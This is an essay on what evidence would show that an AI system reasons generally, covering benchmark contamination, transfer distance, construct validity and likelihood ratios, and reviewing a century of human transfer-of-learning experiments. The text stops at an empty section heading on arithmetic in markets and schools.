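# What evidence would justify claiming that an AI system reasons in a general way

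## What "general reasoning" means, and what else could explain good scores

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or planning, and a single system often does well on many of them. There are two broad explanations. The general reasoning claim is that a single ability explains the system's success across different reasoning tasks and will also work on new ones. The many-narrow-skills account is that the system has many separate skills, each tied to tasks like those in its training, and that the benchmarks mostly contain such tasks. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people for more than a century, in experiments on whether practice at one task improves performance on others.

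Whether an AI system has a single general ability or many separate skills matters for forecasts, because a general ability should let it do work that nobody trained it for, whereas it would have to acquire separate skills one field at a time. The distinction also matters for safety, because a system with a general ability could become capable of something dangerous in a field where its developer neither trained nor tested it.

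The two accounts are the ends of a range, and a given system may well fall somewhere between them. It could have half a dozen fairly broad abilities, for example, or one general ability that works badly outside certain formats.

### Three readings of "general"

In its most modest sense, "general" means that a system succeeds at many tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) defend this reading in *On the Measure of a Model* and propose that evaluators drop the word "intelligence". They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a task environment, which is the average of its task scores (each between 0 and 1), weighted by how often each task occurs in that environment.

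They also plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale, because two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A model with a narrower spread counts as more general, since it reliably solves the easier tasks and its success then drops off sharply as difficulty rises. But a model that solves all of the very easiest tasks and nothing else also has a tiny spread and counts as highly general, so the measure means little without the average.

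Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also treat generality as breadth. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they propose a way to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do what human minds can do, and complain that vague use of the term hampers policymakers as well as researchers. Their scheme covers ten faculties, including reasoning, and compares a system's performance on each with that of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. It deliberately measures what a system accomplishes, not how, so a system above the human median on all ten faculties would be general in this sense whether it had one ability or many.

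On a more ambitious reading, "general" describes the cause of the success. Dhar and colleagues call this view realism: a system does well on many tasks because it has some latent property, one that nobody can observe directly. In their notation, each task has its own function for turning ability into a score, but every function takes the same underlying quantity as input. They say that general intelligence tests for AI and IQ-style comparisons of models with people rest on realism, which they reject. They argue that cognitive science has never settled on a single capacity called intelligence, and that a hidden property adds nothing to the observable curve of how success varies with difficulty.

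In their illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One optimises over all three sports, and the robot copes with all of them. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The last looks for a quantity of "athletic intelligence" and finds none that satisfies the conflicting demands of the three games. The story is weaker evidence against a single general ability than it seems. The conflict is an assumption of the story, and the successful robot works because it learns a representation that transfers flexibly across the sports, which is close to what a believer in a single ability would expect.

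Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave an older reply to the objection that hidden properties add nothing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, they observed that a tester who wants to predict one known outcome can rely on a correlation alone. But a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which no correlation is available, and so needs some idea of the trait behind the scores. Similarly, an average over a known set of tasks is enough for someone buying an AI system for work that resembles those tasks, but predicting what the system will do elsewhere requires a view about what produces the average.

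The remaining reading defines general reasoning by the ability to learn. Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI partly to a book by Ben Goertzel, for which Shane Legg suggested the name in 2001. The book's definition includes the capacity to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for AI systems, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this reading, the skills a system already has don't count as evidence of general reasoning, however many there are.

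The claim that a system reasons in a general way is the causal reading applied only to reasoning, rather than to intelligence as a whole. The claim is meant to explain why the system does well on many kinds of tasks, and if it is true, we would expect the system to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. Breadth alone does not establish the claim, because a large enough collection of narrow skills is also broad.

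### Why it is hard to show that a task is new to a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its developer first creates a base model by adjusting the function's internal numbers until it accurately predicts the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The developer then trains the base model further for particular uses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate worked answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards its own answers when a person or a program judges them correct.

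Both stages make novelty hard to establish. The text collection is too large for anyone to read, and developers seldom publish it. A computer search for a test question will find an exact copy but can miss a translation, or the same problem with trains in place of boats. The later training may include many exercises that resemble a benchmark, and outsiders rarely see those either. Outside researchers therefore mostly have to guess what a language model was trained on, whereas an experimenter can usually say what training a person has had.

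Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model may then score well because it has stored the answers. Burnell and colleagues also worry about models that have already seen strategies for the specific items. They note that many good benchmarks are fully public and therefore exposed to contamination. They recommend private test sets that developers never see, with an independent party to audit the tasks and results.

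Private test items rule out memorised answers but do much less to rule out narrow skill. A model that has never met any item in a private test may still have practised on fifty thousand problems of the same type. Its high score would then be legitimate, but the many-narrow-skills account would predict it too. Evidence of generality depends on how far the test lies from anything in the training, so assessing it requires some way of describing that distance.

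### Near and far transfer

In psychology, transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Near transfer is to tasks much like the trained one, and far transfer is to tasks that differ from it in subject, form or setting. The distinction is a matter of degree, and for a long time researchers applied it loosely. *How People Learn* (US National Academies, 2000) describes an account in which near transfer is between similar school tasks and far transfer is from school to life outside it, which covers only one kind of difference.

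Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this looseness for a century of inconclusive argument about whether far transfer occurs at all. Researchers were comparing studies that differed in several ways at once. Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions instead of a single scale. Three concern the content of the transfer, or what the learner carries over, and six concern the context, or how the setting of the learning differs from that of the test. The table lists all nine and how each applies to a language model.

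| Dimension | What varies | Bearing on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | | |
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure, a way of representing problems, or a general principle | Carries over: a model may learn a routine for one problem type or a principle behind many |
| Performance change | Gains in speed, in accuracy, or in the choice of approach | Carries over, chiefly as accuracy and approach |
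| Memory demands | Carrying out a method on request, recognising that it fits, or recalling it unaided | Carries over: the question may name the method or leave it out |
| **Context** | | |
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Carries over fully |
| Physical context | The place | Hardly applies |
| Temporal context | The time since learning | Hardly applies: a finished model does not forget as the months pass |
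| Functional context | The purpose, such as schoolwork, paid work or play | Carries over: an exam question differs from a working request |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | Applies weakly, where several models work together |
| Modality | The form, such as text, speech, multiple choice or practical work | Carries over: text, images, code, multiple choice or open answers |

*Transfer*, a teaching review for the life sciences, gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. This is near transfer in some ways, because the subject is nearly the same and only weeks have passed. It is also far transfer, because the place is different, the purpose has changed from coursework to family life, and the form has changed from exam questions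 to conversation. If a language model were asked the relative's question, place and time would not apply, and the distance left to measure would be almost entirely in purpose and form.

Even distance in subject can mislead. The review compares two studies of quizzing. In one, students applied what they had learned about bat wings to the design of aircraft wings. In the other, students failed to carry learning from one concept in a textbook chapter on evolution to another concept in the same section. The wings share a principle despite their different subjects, which the molecular clock and the genetic differences between species do not, although they appear in the same chapter. A benchmark maker who measures distance by subject headings could therefore overestimate or underestimate how far apart two tasks are.

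The content dimensions matter as much as the context ones. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training for older people, summarises Barnett and Ceci as saying that transfer is most likely when the learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and the new task puts little load on memory. Applied to models, this means that a test requires nearer transfer when its instructions specify the method than when the same problems come without that hint.

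Tasks can also differ in ways that the nine dimensions don't cover. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, report that researchers still agree on little about when skills carry over, partly because "context" means different things in different branches of psychology. In their experiment, 241 people played a computer game. In one version the colours and sizes of the objects kept the same meaning throughout, and in the other the meanings changed every 50 moves, with the current ones always on the screen. Switching to the changing version in the last round disrupted performance, though that version may simply be harder. The two versions had the same subject, place, purpose and form, and differed only in predictability, which is not one of the nine dimensions.

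*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), a theoretical framework for testing text-based AI systems, proposes applying Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy to machines. One of its measures is the rate at which performance falls as transfer distance grows. This is a sensible measure, since performance should fall quickly for narrow skills and slowly for a general ability. But distance has to be measured from what the model was trained on, and a base model's training touches nearly every subject that people write about. The measurement is more reliable when researchers add a known course of training themselves and test the model before and after, though it then covers only what that added training contributed.

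### Whether a test measures reasoning at all

A task can be new to a model and still not test reasoning. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The "construct" is the ability itself, which the tester assumes exists but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for psychologists who measured traits such as anxiety, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct in the same sense.

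Cronbach and Meehl compared construct validity with two older ways of checking a test. Criterion validity is a test's correlation with an outcome that the tester already accepts as the thing of interest, as when an employer checks an aptitude test against later job performance. To establish content validity, the tester defines a universe of items, such as all the words in a spelling syllabus, and shows that the test samples it systematically. They argued that a tester needs construct validation whenever no outcome or universe of items is fully adequate to define the quality being tested. Reasoning is such a case, because nobody has a complete list of reasoning tasks to sample from, and there is no outside measure of a system's reasoning that everyone would accept.

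Their worked example shows what the tester does instead. Suppose that scores on a test, X, correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester therefore gathers other results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class, vocational aims or values. If X measured ambition, it should correlate with those, so the tester can fairly safely drop ambition as an explanation.

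Later writers named the two halves of this procedure. Convergent validity means that a test's scores correlate with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they correlate much more weakly, or not at all, with measures of different abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to benchmarks for language models, treats content, criterion, convergent and discriminant validity as features of one overarching construct validity. It adds face validity, which is whether a test looks at first sight like a fair test of its subject.

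Take mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* names four benchmarks for it, MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench, and asks for some convergence among their scores if they measure the same thing. The simplest statistical model of such convergence is the latent factor model, which in its one-factor form can be written

score of a model on a benchmark = (weight of the benchmark) × (ability of the model) + (remainder peculiar to that benchmark).

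If one ability largely determines benchmark scores, scores on the benchmarks that depend heavily on it will rise and fall together from model to model. A "general factor" is the statistical term for a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests.

Convergence does not by itself favour the general reasoning claim. Separate skills could also rise together, since developers who gather more data and spend more on training tend to improve many skills at once. Discriminant validity is also awkward to establish, because if reasoning is general, scores in mathematics, law and logic puzzles should all converge. The contrast then has to come from something other than reasoning, such as the recall of facts.

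Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzle benchmarks, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They found that a model that does better on one need not do better on the other, and they count this against the puzzles. They are right if popular preference is the outcome that matters, since the puzzles then lack criterion validity. But if preference reflects tone, layout and helpfulness, a good test of reasoning should correlate only weakly with it. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that when an expected correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation alone does not show which.

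A good score can have several explanations besides general reasoning and contamination. Cronbach and Meehl ask whether a test called "interpretation of data" measures quantitative reasoning, reading ability, or just habits of response. Burnell and colleagues point out that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores, for both people and AI systems, and recommend testing every faculty in several formats. They also note that how intelligent a model seems depends on its harness, the software around the model in a test, much as a person might seem more intelligent when given a calculator.

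### Weighing a result

Cronbach and Meehl's tester gave up academic ambition because ambition predicted correlations that did not appear. A rule for AI follows from the same way of thinking. A result favours the general reasoning claim only if it is likelier under that claim than under the many-narrow-skills account. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

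likelihood ratio = P(result, if the general reasoning claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the many-narrow-skills account is true).

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the claim after seeing the result are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system earns a high score on a well-known benchmark. If the system reasons generally, the probability of such a score is 0.9. If it has only many narrow skills, the probability is 0.8, because its training contained many similar problems. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which moves someone who thought general reasoning 50 per cent likely to 53 per cent. Now suppose instead that the system succeeds at a new task very unlike anything in its training. The task is hard, so a general reasoner might succeed with probability 0.6, and a collection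 of narrow skills with probability 0.05. The ratio is 12, which moves the same person from 50 per cent to 92. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent would reach only 11 per cent after the benchmark alone, and 57 per cent after the new task alone.

Adding more benchmarks is a poor substitute for testing on more remote tasks. At these figures, it would take about 21 high scores to equal the one success on a remote task, even if the scores were independent. Scores on similar benchmarks are not independent, because the same part of the training data can produce them all.

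The ratio of 12 depends mostly on the 0.05, which is only as reliable as the evidence that the task was remote. If similar problems turn out to have circulated online, so that narrow skills would have succeeded with probability 0.4, the ratio falls from 12 to 1.5 even though the system's performance hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. The system in the example would fail the remote task with probability 0.4 under the general reasoning claim and 0.95 under the rival account. The ratio is about 0.42, so a failure would lower the probability of the general reasoning claim from 50 to about 30 per cent. That is much weaker evidence against generality than a success would have been for it. The evidence would be weaker still if the task also demanded something besides reasoning, such as a very long answer, where a good reasoner might make a mistake.

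All of this depends on fixing the probabilities before the result is known, because an account that can be adjusted afterward to fit any result doesn't predict any of them. For example, a defender of narrow skills can respond to any success by saying that the training must have contained something similar, and a defender of general reasoning can respond to any failure by saying that the test was unfair.

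## Does practice at one task improve others? Experiments from 1901 onward

For most of Western history, teachers assumed that hard study in one subject strengthened the mind for all the others, a belief psychologists call the theory of formal discipline. Nisbett's *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* traces it back 2,500 years to Plato, who thought that training in arithmetic made even dull students quicker at everything else. Nineteenth-century writers on education similarly defended Latin and German as exercise for observation, judgment and reasoning. The belief still influences policy. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) cites a report to the British government which argued that mathematics "disciplines the mind".

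Formal discipline is a claim about general reasoning in people. On this view, reasoning, memory and attention are each a single ability that any demanding material will exercise. The psychologist William James tested the idea on himself around 1890 and found that practice in memorising Milton's *Paradise Lost* did not help him memorise French poetry.

### Estimating areas

Thorndike and Woodworth reported the first substantial series of experiments in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They tested a person on one task, trained the person on another until performance improved, and then repeated the first test.

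In the experiment they describe most fully, six people estimated the areas of about 125 pieces of paper in square centimetres. Some pieces were rectangles, and others were triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size. Each person then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres for one to two thousand trials, checking the true area immediately after each guess. They then repeated the original test without checking their guesses. The table gives each person's average error in square centimetres.

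| Person | Rectangles, before and after training | Other shapes, before and after training | Practice rectangles, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 9.0 → 6.0 | 15.8 → 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Be. | 21.9 → 6.4 | 28.0 → 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Br. | 24.2 → 14.7 | 22.5 → 18.7 | 3.7 |
| J. W. | 7.7 → 8.6 | 12.7 → 21.0 | 1.5 |
| W. | 11.6 → 3.3 | 17.0 → 20.0 | 4.0 |
| E. B. | 9.8 → 4.1 | 10.5 → 7.9 | 0.4 |

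Across the six people, the average error fell by about half on rectangles but only by about a fifth on other shapes. Be. accounts for all the improvement on other shapes, since the average error for the remaining five was 15.7 both before and after training. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed Be.'s improvement to noticing a tendency to err in one direction during training and learning to allow for it whatever the shape. Even rectangles became harder for most people once they could no longer check each answer.

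Results for other quantities were equally patchy. W. practised judging lines of 0.5 to 1.5 inches until the error was 22 per cent of its starting level, but W.'s total error on lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Training on plain weights of 40 to 120 grams cut W.'s average error on everyday objects of similar weight from 47 grams to 18, but T.'s only from 22.6 to 19.9. N. at first had little idea how big a square centimetre was, and two minutes of looking at four sample areas cut N.'s error on the smaller test pieces to 38 per cent of its original level. Thorndike and Woodworth point out that if training had strengthened some general power of discrimination, the benefit should have appeared fairly evenly across people and tests.

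They also had five people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on other letter pairs, misspelled words and capital letters. This time, eight untrained people took three of the tests twice. Their second attempts took 95, 91 and 86 per cent as long as their first, which shows how much faster people can get just by repeating a test. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the trained group had not gained speed or accuracy as a general ability.

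The evidence is weak by modern standards. The groups were tiny, the area experiment had no untrained comparison group, and judging sizes is very different from reasoning. The experimenters also acknowledged that training might leave a person no better at a second task but quicker to learn it, and they did not test for that. If general reasoning means the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, testing for faster learning is more important.

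### Identical elements

Based on these results, Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice at one task improves another only where the two have identical elements. Learning addition, for example, helps with multiplication because multiplying includes adding. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", which is close to the many-narrow-skills account. Their theory dominated the subject for decades.

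In 1924 Thorndike reported how much high-school pupils' scores on an intelligence test had risen over a year, depending on which subjects they took. According to Attridge and Inglis, French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, and arithmetic, geometry and algebra with almost none. A second round in 1925–26 added 5,000 pupils. When the two rounds were averaged, the group made up of algebra, geometry and trigonometry had the largest gain, 2.99 points, compared with 0.83 for physical training and 0.79 for Latin and French. But the figures were unstable, and the gain for the group that included civics and economics went from 0.27 points in the first round to 5.50 in the second.

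The pupils who started with the highest scores gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike thought this explained the reputation of the classics, because able pupils had studied Greek and Latin and those subjects then seemed to have made them able. If the most able pupils all took physical education and dramatic art, he argued, those subjects would seem to produce good thinkers too. Anyone comparing people who chose different subjects therefore has to separate the effects of the subjects from differences that already existed between the people.

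### Teaching a principle

The psychologist Charles Judd thought Thorndike had left out the learner's understanding. In an experiment he reported in 1908, two groups of boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Only one group had learned the theory of refraction. At first the two groups did about equally well, since all the boys had to learn to handle the darts. When the water was reduced to four inches, the boys without the theory kept making large errors, while the others adjusted quickly.

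The experiment became a standard argument for teaching general principles, but Judd reported neither the number of boys nor their scores. In 1941, Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder published a version that reported both. They replaced the darts with an air gun, because darts bounced off the water, and divided 90 eighth-grade boys into three equal groups. The first group received no explanation, the second read a short explanation of refraction, and the third read the same explanation with one added sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further. Each boy fired until he had hit the centre of the target three times in a row. The table gives the average number of shots this took at each depth.

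| Group | Six inches of water | Two inches of water |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder took this as confirmation that theory helps transfer, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The boys who had read about refraction did somewhat better at both depths, and all three groups improved by about three shots between the first depth and the second. This differed from Judd's result, in which the theory made no difference until the depth changed. The only difference clearly larger than chance would readily produce was the gap at two inches between the boys with the fullest explanation and those with none.

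The two experiments also do not refute the theory of identical elements. In 1903 Thorndike had listed ideas of method and general principles among the most important elements that two tasks can share. By that definition, the principle of refraction is an identical element of shooting at targets six inches and two inches underwater. But so broad a definition lets the theory explain any case of transfer after the fact. Thorndike defined identical elements as mental processes with the same cell action in the brain, and conceded that it was often impossible to tell which features of two abilities were identical.

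### Counting what two tasks share

Mark Singley and John Anderson made the theory much easier to test in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They described a skill as a set of production rules, each of which says that if a person has a certain goal in a certain situation, the person takes a certain step. Researchers can write out the rules that each of two tasks requires, check on a computer that the rules really do perform the tasks, and count how many appear in both lists. In its simplest form, the prediction is

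expected saving in learning = (rules the new task shares with the old one) ÷ (all the rules the new task needs).

Suppose a new text editor requires 40 rules, and someone who knows an older editor already has 30 of them. That person should be spared about three-quarters of the learning. Singley and Anderson tested this idea on real text editors. People who had learned one line-by-line editor picked up another very quickly, even though the commands were different, because the steps for planning a change were the same. Less of their learning carried over to a full-screen editor, which shared fewer of the rules.

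This account reconciles much of Thorndike's view with much of Judd's, because a rule may be as specific as which key to press or as abstract as how to break a problem into parts. It also commits researchers to a prediction before anyone takes the test. But it requires someone to write out the rules, which is feasible for text editing but not for most reasoning, and nobody can yet do it for a large language model.

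### From 7 digits to 79

A person's digit span is the longest list of digits they can repeat in order after hearing it once. For most adults it is around seven, and psychologists long treated it as a measure of short-term memory capacity. An old study had found that students could increase their span with practice, but it gave no details about how. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Anders Ericsson recalls repeating the study with William Chase, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, to find out. Their subject was Steve Faloon, a fairly typical undergraduate.

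*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that more than 230 hours of practice raised one participant's memory span from 7 digits to 79. On other memory tests with digits, he matched experts who had trained all their lives.

Faloon, a long-distance runner, had learned to store groups of digits as running times. He could remember 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. This code didn't work for letters, and when the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span was ordinary. A larger short-term memory would have held more letters too. A tester who had only the digit results would probably conclude that his short-term memory had grown about elevenfold, and the agreement among several digit tests would seem to confirm it.

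Both explanations predicted high scores on digits, so only the letter test could distinguish between them. The letter test was still similar to the training, since he listened to a list and repeated it in order. A test can expose a narrow skill even if it resembles the training in other respects, as long as it removes what the skill depends on.

Faloon is a single case, but other experts have similar skills. Chase and Ericsson, in a longer report on the research, note that skilled mental calculators usually have digit spans two or three times the normal length, and that expert telegraphers can lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message. In each case, the exceptional memory is in the expert's own field.

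### Can people learn rules that apply everywhere?

By the 1980s most psychologists doubted that training in one subject could improve reasoning in others. In *Teaching reasoning*, Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) argued that this view was too pessimistic, and that even brief lessons in abstract rules could improve reasoning about everyday events.

Their best example is the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples tend to resemble the population they come from more closely than small ones do. In a well-known problem, about 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and about 15 in another, and people are asked which hospital records more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital does, because small samples vary more. In the original study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, only 10 of 50 people got this right, and 28 thought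 the hospitals would be about equal (recounted in Cresswell and Speelman, 2020, *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*).

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the formal properties of the law of large numbers in short laboratory sessions. Afterward, the participants used statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully on a wide range of everyday problems. The researchers inferred that people already have a rough version of the rule that isn't tied to any particular subject, and that teaching can improve it. Later classroom experiments with 276 university, secondary and middle school students also found gains across different topics and kinds of problem.

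In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied longer training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine, which teaches students to deal with uncertain evidence, greatly improved statistical and methodological reasoning, but training in chemistry did not improve it. If advanced study of any kind improved reasoning in general, chemistry should have helped too.

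These results are hard to fit with the strictest version of Thorndike's view, because learning one rule helped people with problems about quite different things. But each result shows only that one broadly useful rule can transfer. Someone who understands sample size will reason better about hospitals, sports results and restaurant reviews, but may be no better at logic.

How well direct teaching of logic works depends heavily on the rule taught. Attridge and Inglis describe a 1986 experiment in which students had 40 hours of training in the logic of "if" statements. The students were tested on the Wason selection task, which uses cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. In a typical version, people see D, K, 3 and 7 and must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since only a D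 paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. About a tenth of people get it right, and the training produced no significant improvement. Some psychologists doubt that the task measures this kind of reasoning at all, so the failure may partly reflect the test.

### A year of mathematics

Attridge and Inglis tested whether studying mathematics improves logical reasoning by following students in England, aged about 16, through their first year of optional advanced study. Forty-four took mathematics, and 38 took English literature without mathematics. All judged the same 32 abstract inferences at the start and end of the year. The mathematics course did not teach the logic of "if" statements, and only one of 929 questions in recent examinations contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

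Each inference started from a rule about a card, such as "if it has a T, it also has a 7". The table shows how the mathematics students' answers changed, in standard deviations. The literature students' answers did not change significantly on any of the four inferences.

| Further fact | Proposed conclusion | Valid in standard logic? | Change in how often mathematics students accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
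| There is a T | There is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| There is no 7 | There is no T | Yes | −0.45 |
| There is a 7 | There is a T | No | −0.47 |
| There is no T | There is no 7 | No | −0.61 |

The students became better at rejecting the two invalid inferences, but they also rejected a valid one more often. Their answers moved 0.49 standard deviations toward standard logic and 0.88 toward a narrower reading, in which an "if" statement is relevant only when its first half is true. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement in logic, but not the shift toward the narrower reading behind it.

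Attridge and Inglis also measured abstract pattern-finding and the tendency to override a tempting wrong answer. Neither improved significantly more in the mathematics group, and neither accounted for the change in reasoning about "if". Attridge and Inglis suggest that this change came from the daily work of mathematics. Solving an equation means starting from an assumption and working forward to what follows, which exercises the inference from T to 7 and seldom the one from no 7 to no T. If they are right, the students carried a particular habit from algebra to a task with no algebra in it. That is real transfer across subjects and fits the idea of shared rules, but it is much less transfer than Plato promised.

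The students had chosen their own subjects, and the mathematics group began the year with higher scores on the pattern-finding test (9.6 out of 18, against 6.9). The main result held after statistical adjustment for the differences, but this does not show that the same course would change students who did not want to take it. Cresswell and Speelman compared a broader range of people, from first-year students with weak school mathematics to mathematics academics. Those with more mathematical training generally solved more of the reasoning problems, including the hospital and card problems. But the study compared different people at one time, so it also could not separate the effect of the training from the abilities of those who stayed in mathematics.

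## People who solve a problem in one setting and miss it in another

A person can know the right method for a problem and still not use it. If a training experiment records only whether scores rise, researchers can't distinguish this failure from never having learned the method. Around 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, psychologists at the University of Michigan, found a way to separate the two.

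### The tumour and the fortress

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. A strong ray would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. A good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unaided. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants reached it, both after he prompted them.

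Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives and a small group would not. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, though one problem is military and the other medical.

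People could use the story when they knew it was relevant. In an experiment with 142 students, 8 per cent of those who read no story solved the puzzle, compared with 76 per cent of those who read the story and were told it might help. Another group read about a general who splits up a parade so that the whole country can watch. His solution was almost word for word the same as in the first story, but his problem was different, and 49 per cent of this group solved the puzzle. The students were therefore using the match between the two problems as well as copying the solution.

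A later experiment tested whether people would see the connection for themselves. Twenty-seven students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, thinking it was a test of recall. They then tried the tumour puzzle. The instructions for 12 of them included one extra sentence saying that an earlier story might give them a hint. Eleven of those 12 solved the puzzle, but only 3 of the other 15 did. Two of these three gave incomplete answers and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the link without a hint.

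The students without the hint had the method but did not notice that it applied. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 points. An inability to apply the story cannot explain it either, since nearly everyone with the hint managed to do so.

In a last experiment, students memorised only the fortress story, and 43 per cent solved the puzzle before any hint. Some of the students had started on the puzzle before they read the story, which might have made them more alert to a clue, but they did no better than the others. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint produced significantly more solutions.

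### What helps people notice

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical figures from the experiments done by then: about 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle with no story, 30 per cent with the story, and 75 per cent with the story and a hint. Holyoak and Koh doubted whether the rise from 10 to 30 per cent showed that people had spontaneously noticed the connection. People who read a story in a laboratory and get a puzzle minutes later may well suspect that the two are related.

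To remove that clue, they used an ordinary psychology course. Some classes had a textbook that explained the tumour puzzle and its solution, and others had different textbooks. Three to seven days after the first group discussed the puzzle in class, students from both groups came to a laboratory and read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass around it. Nobody mentioned the course. Of the 21 students who had studied the tumour puzzle, 17 thought of converging lasers, compared with one of the 10 others.

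So people sometimes apply a solution to a new problem in a new setting without help. But a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. Holyoak and Koh concluded that superficial resemblance affects whether people think of an earlier problem, and that shared structure matters more once somebody has pointed out the link.

Giving people two examples also helps. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had participants read the fortress story and one about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw their buckets of water at a blaze at once, and write down how the stories were alike. They were more likely to solve the tumour puzzle than people who had read only one such story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, added a group that read both stories without comparing them, and then tested the effect of a delay. The table shows their results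 beside the earlier ones.

| What people had read | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| No story (Gick and Holyoak) | 8% | – |
| Fortress story among three (Gick and Holyoak) | 20% | 92% (a separate group) |
| Fortress story alone (Gick and Holyoak) | 43% | 76% |
| Two stories, not compared (Catrambone and Holyoak) | 16% | 74% |
| Two stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
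| Two stories, compared, then 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories roughly tripled the number of people who solved the puzzle unaided, but did not increase the total after the hint. Each group had only 19 people, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that comparison helped people notice the connection rather than apply it.

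The benefit was also easily lost. After people spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study, the unaided solution rate fell to about that of people given no story, although most could still solve the puzzle when told to use the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak did eventually get more unaided solutions after a week, but they had to use three stories, ask detailed questions about what the stories shared, and reword the puzzle slightly to bring out the same feature.

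Other researchers have supported the main finding. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) called comparing examples the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication of the 1983 work, which succeeded. In that study, adding a statement of the principle to a pair of stories clearly increased transfer.

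### Arithmetic in markets and schools

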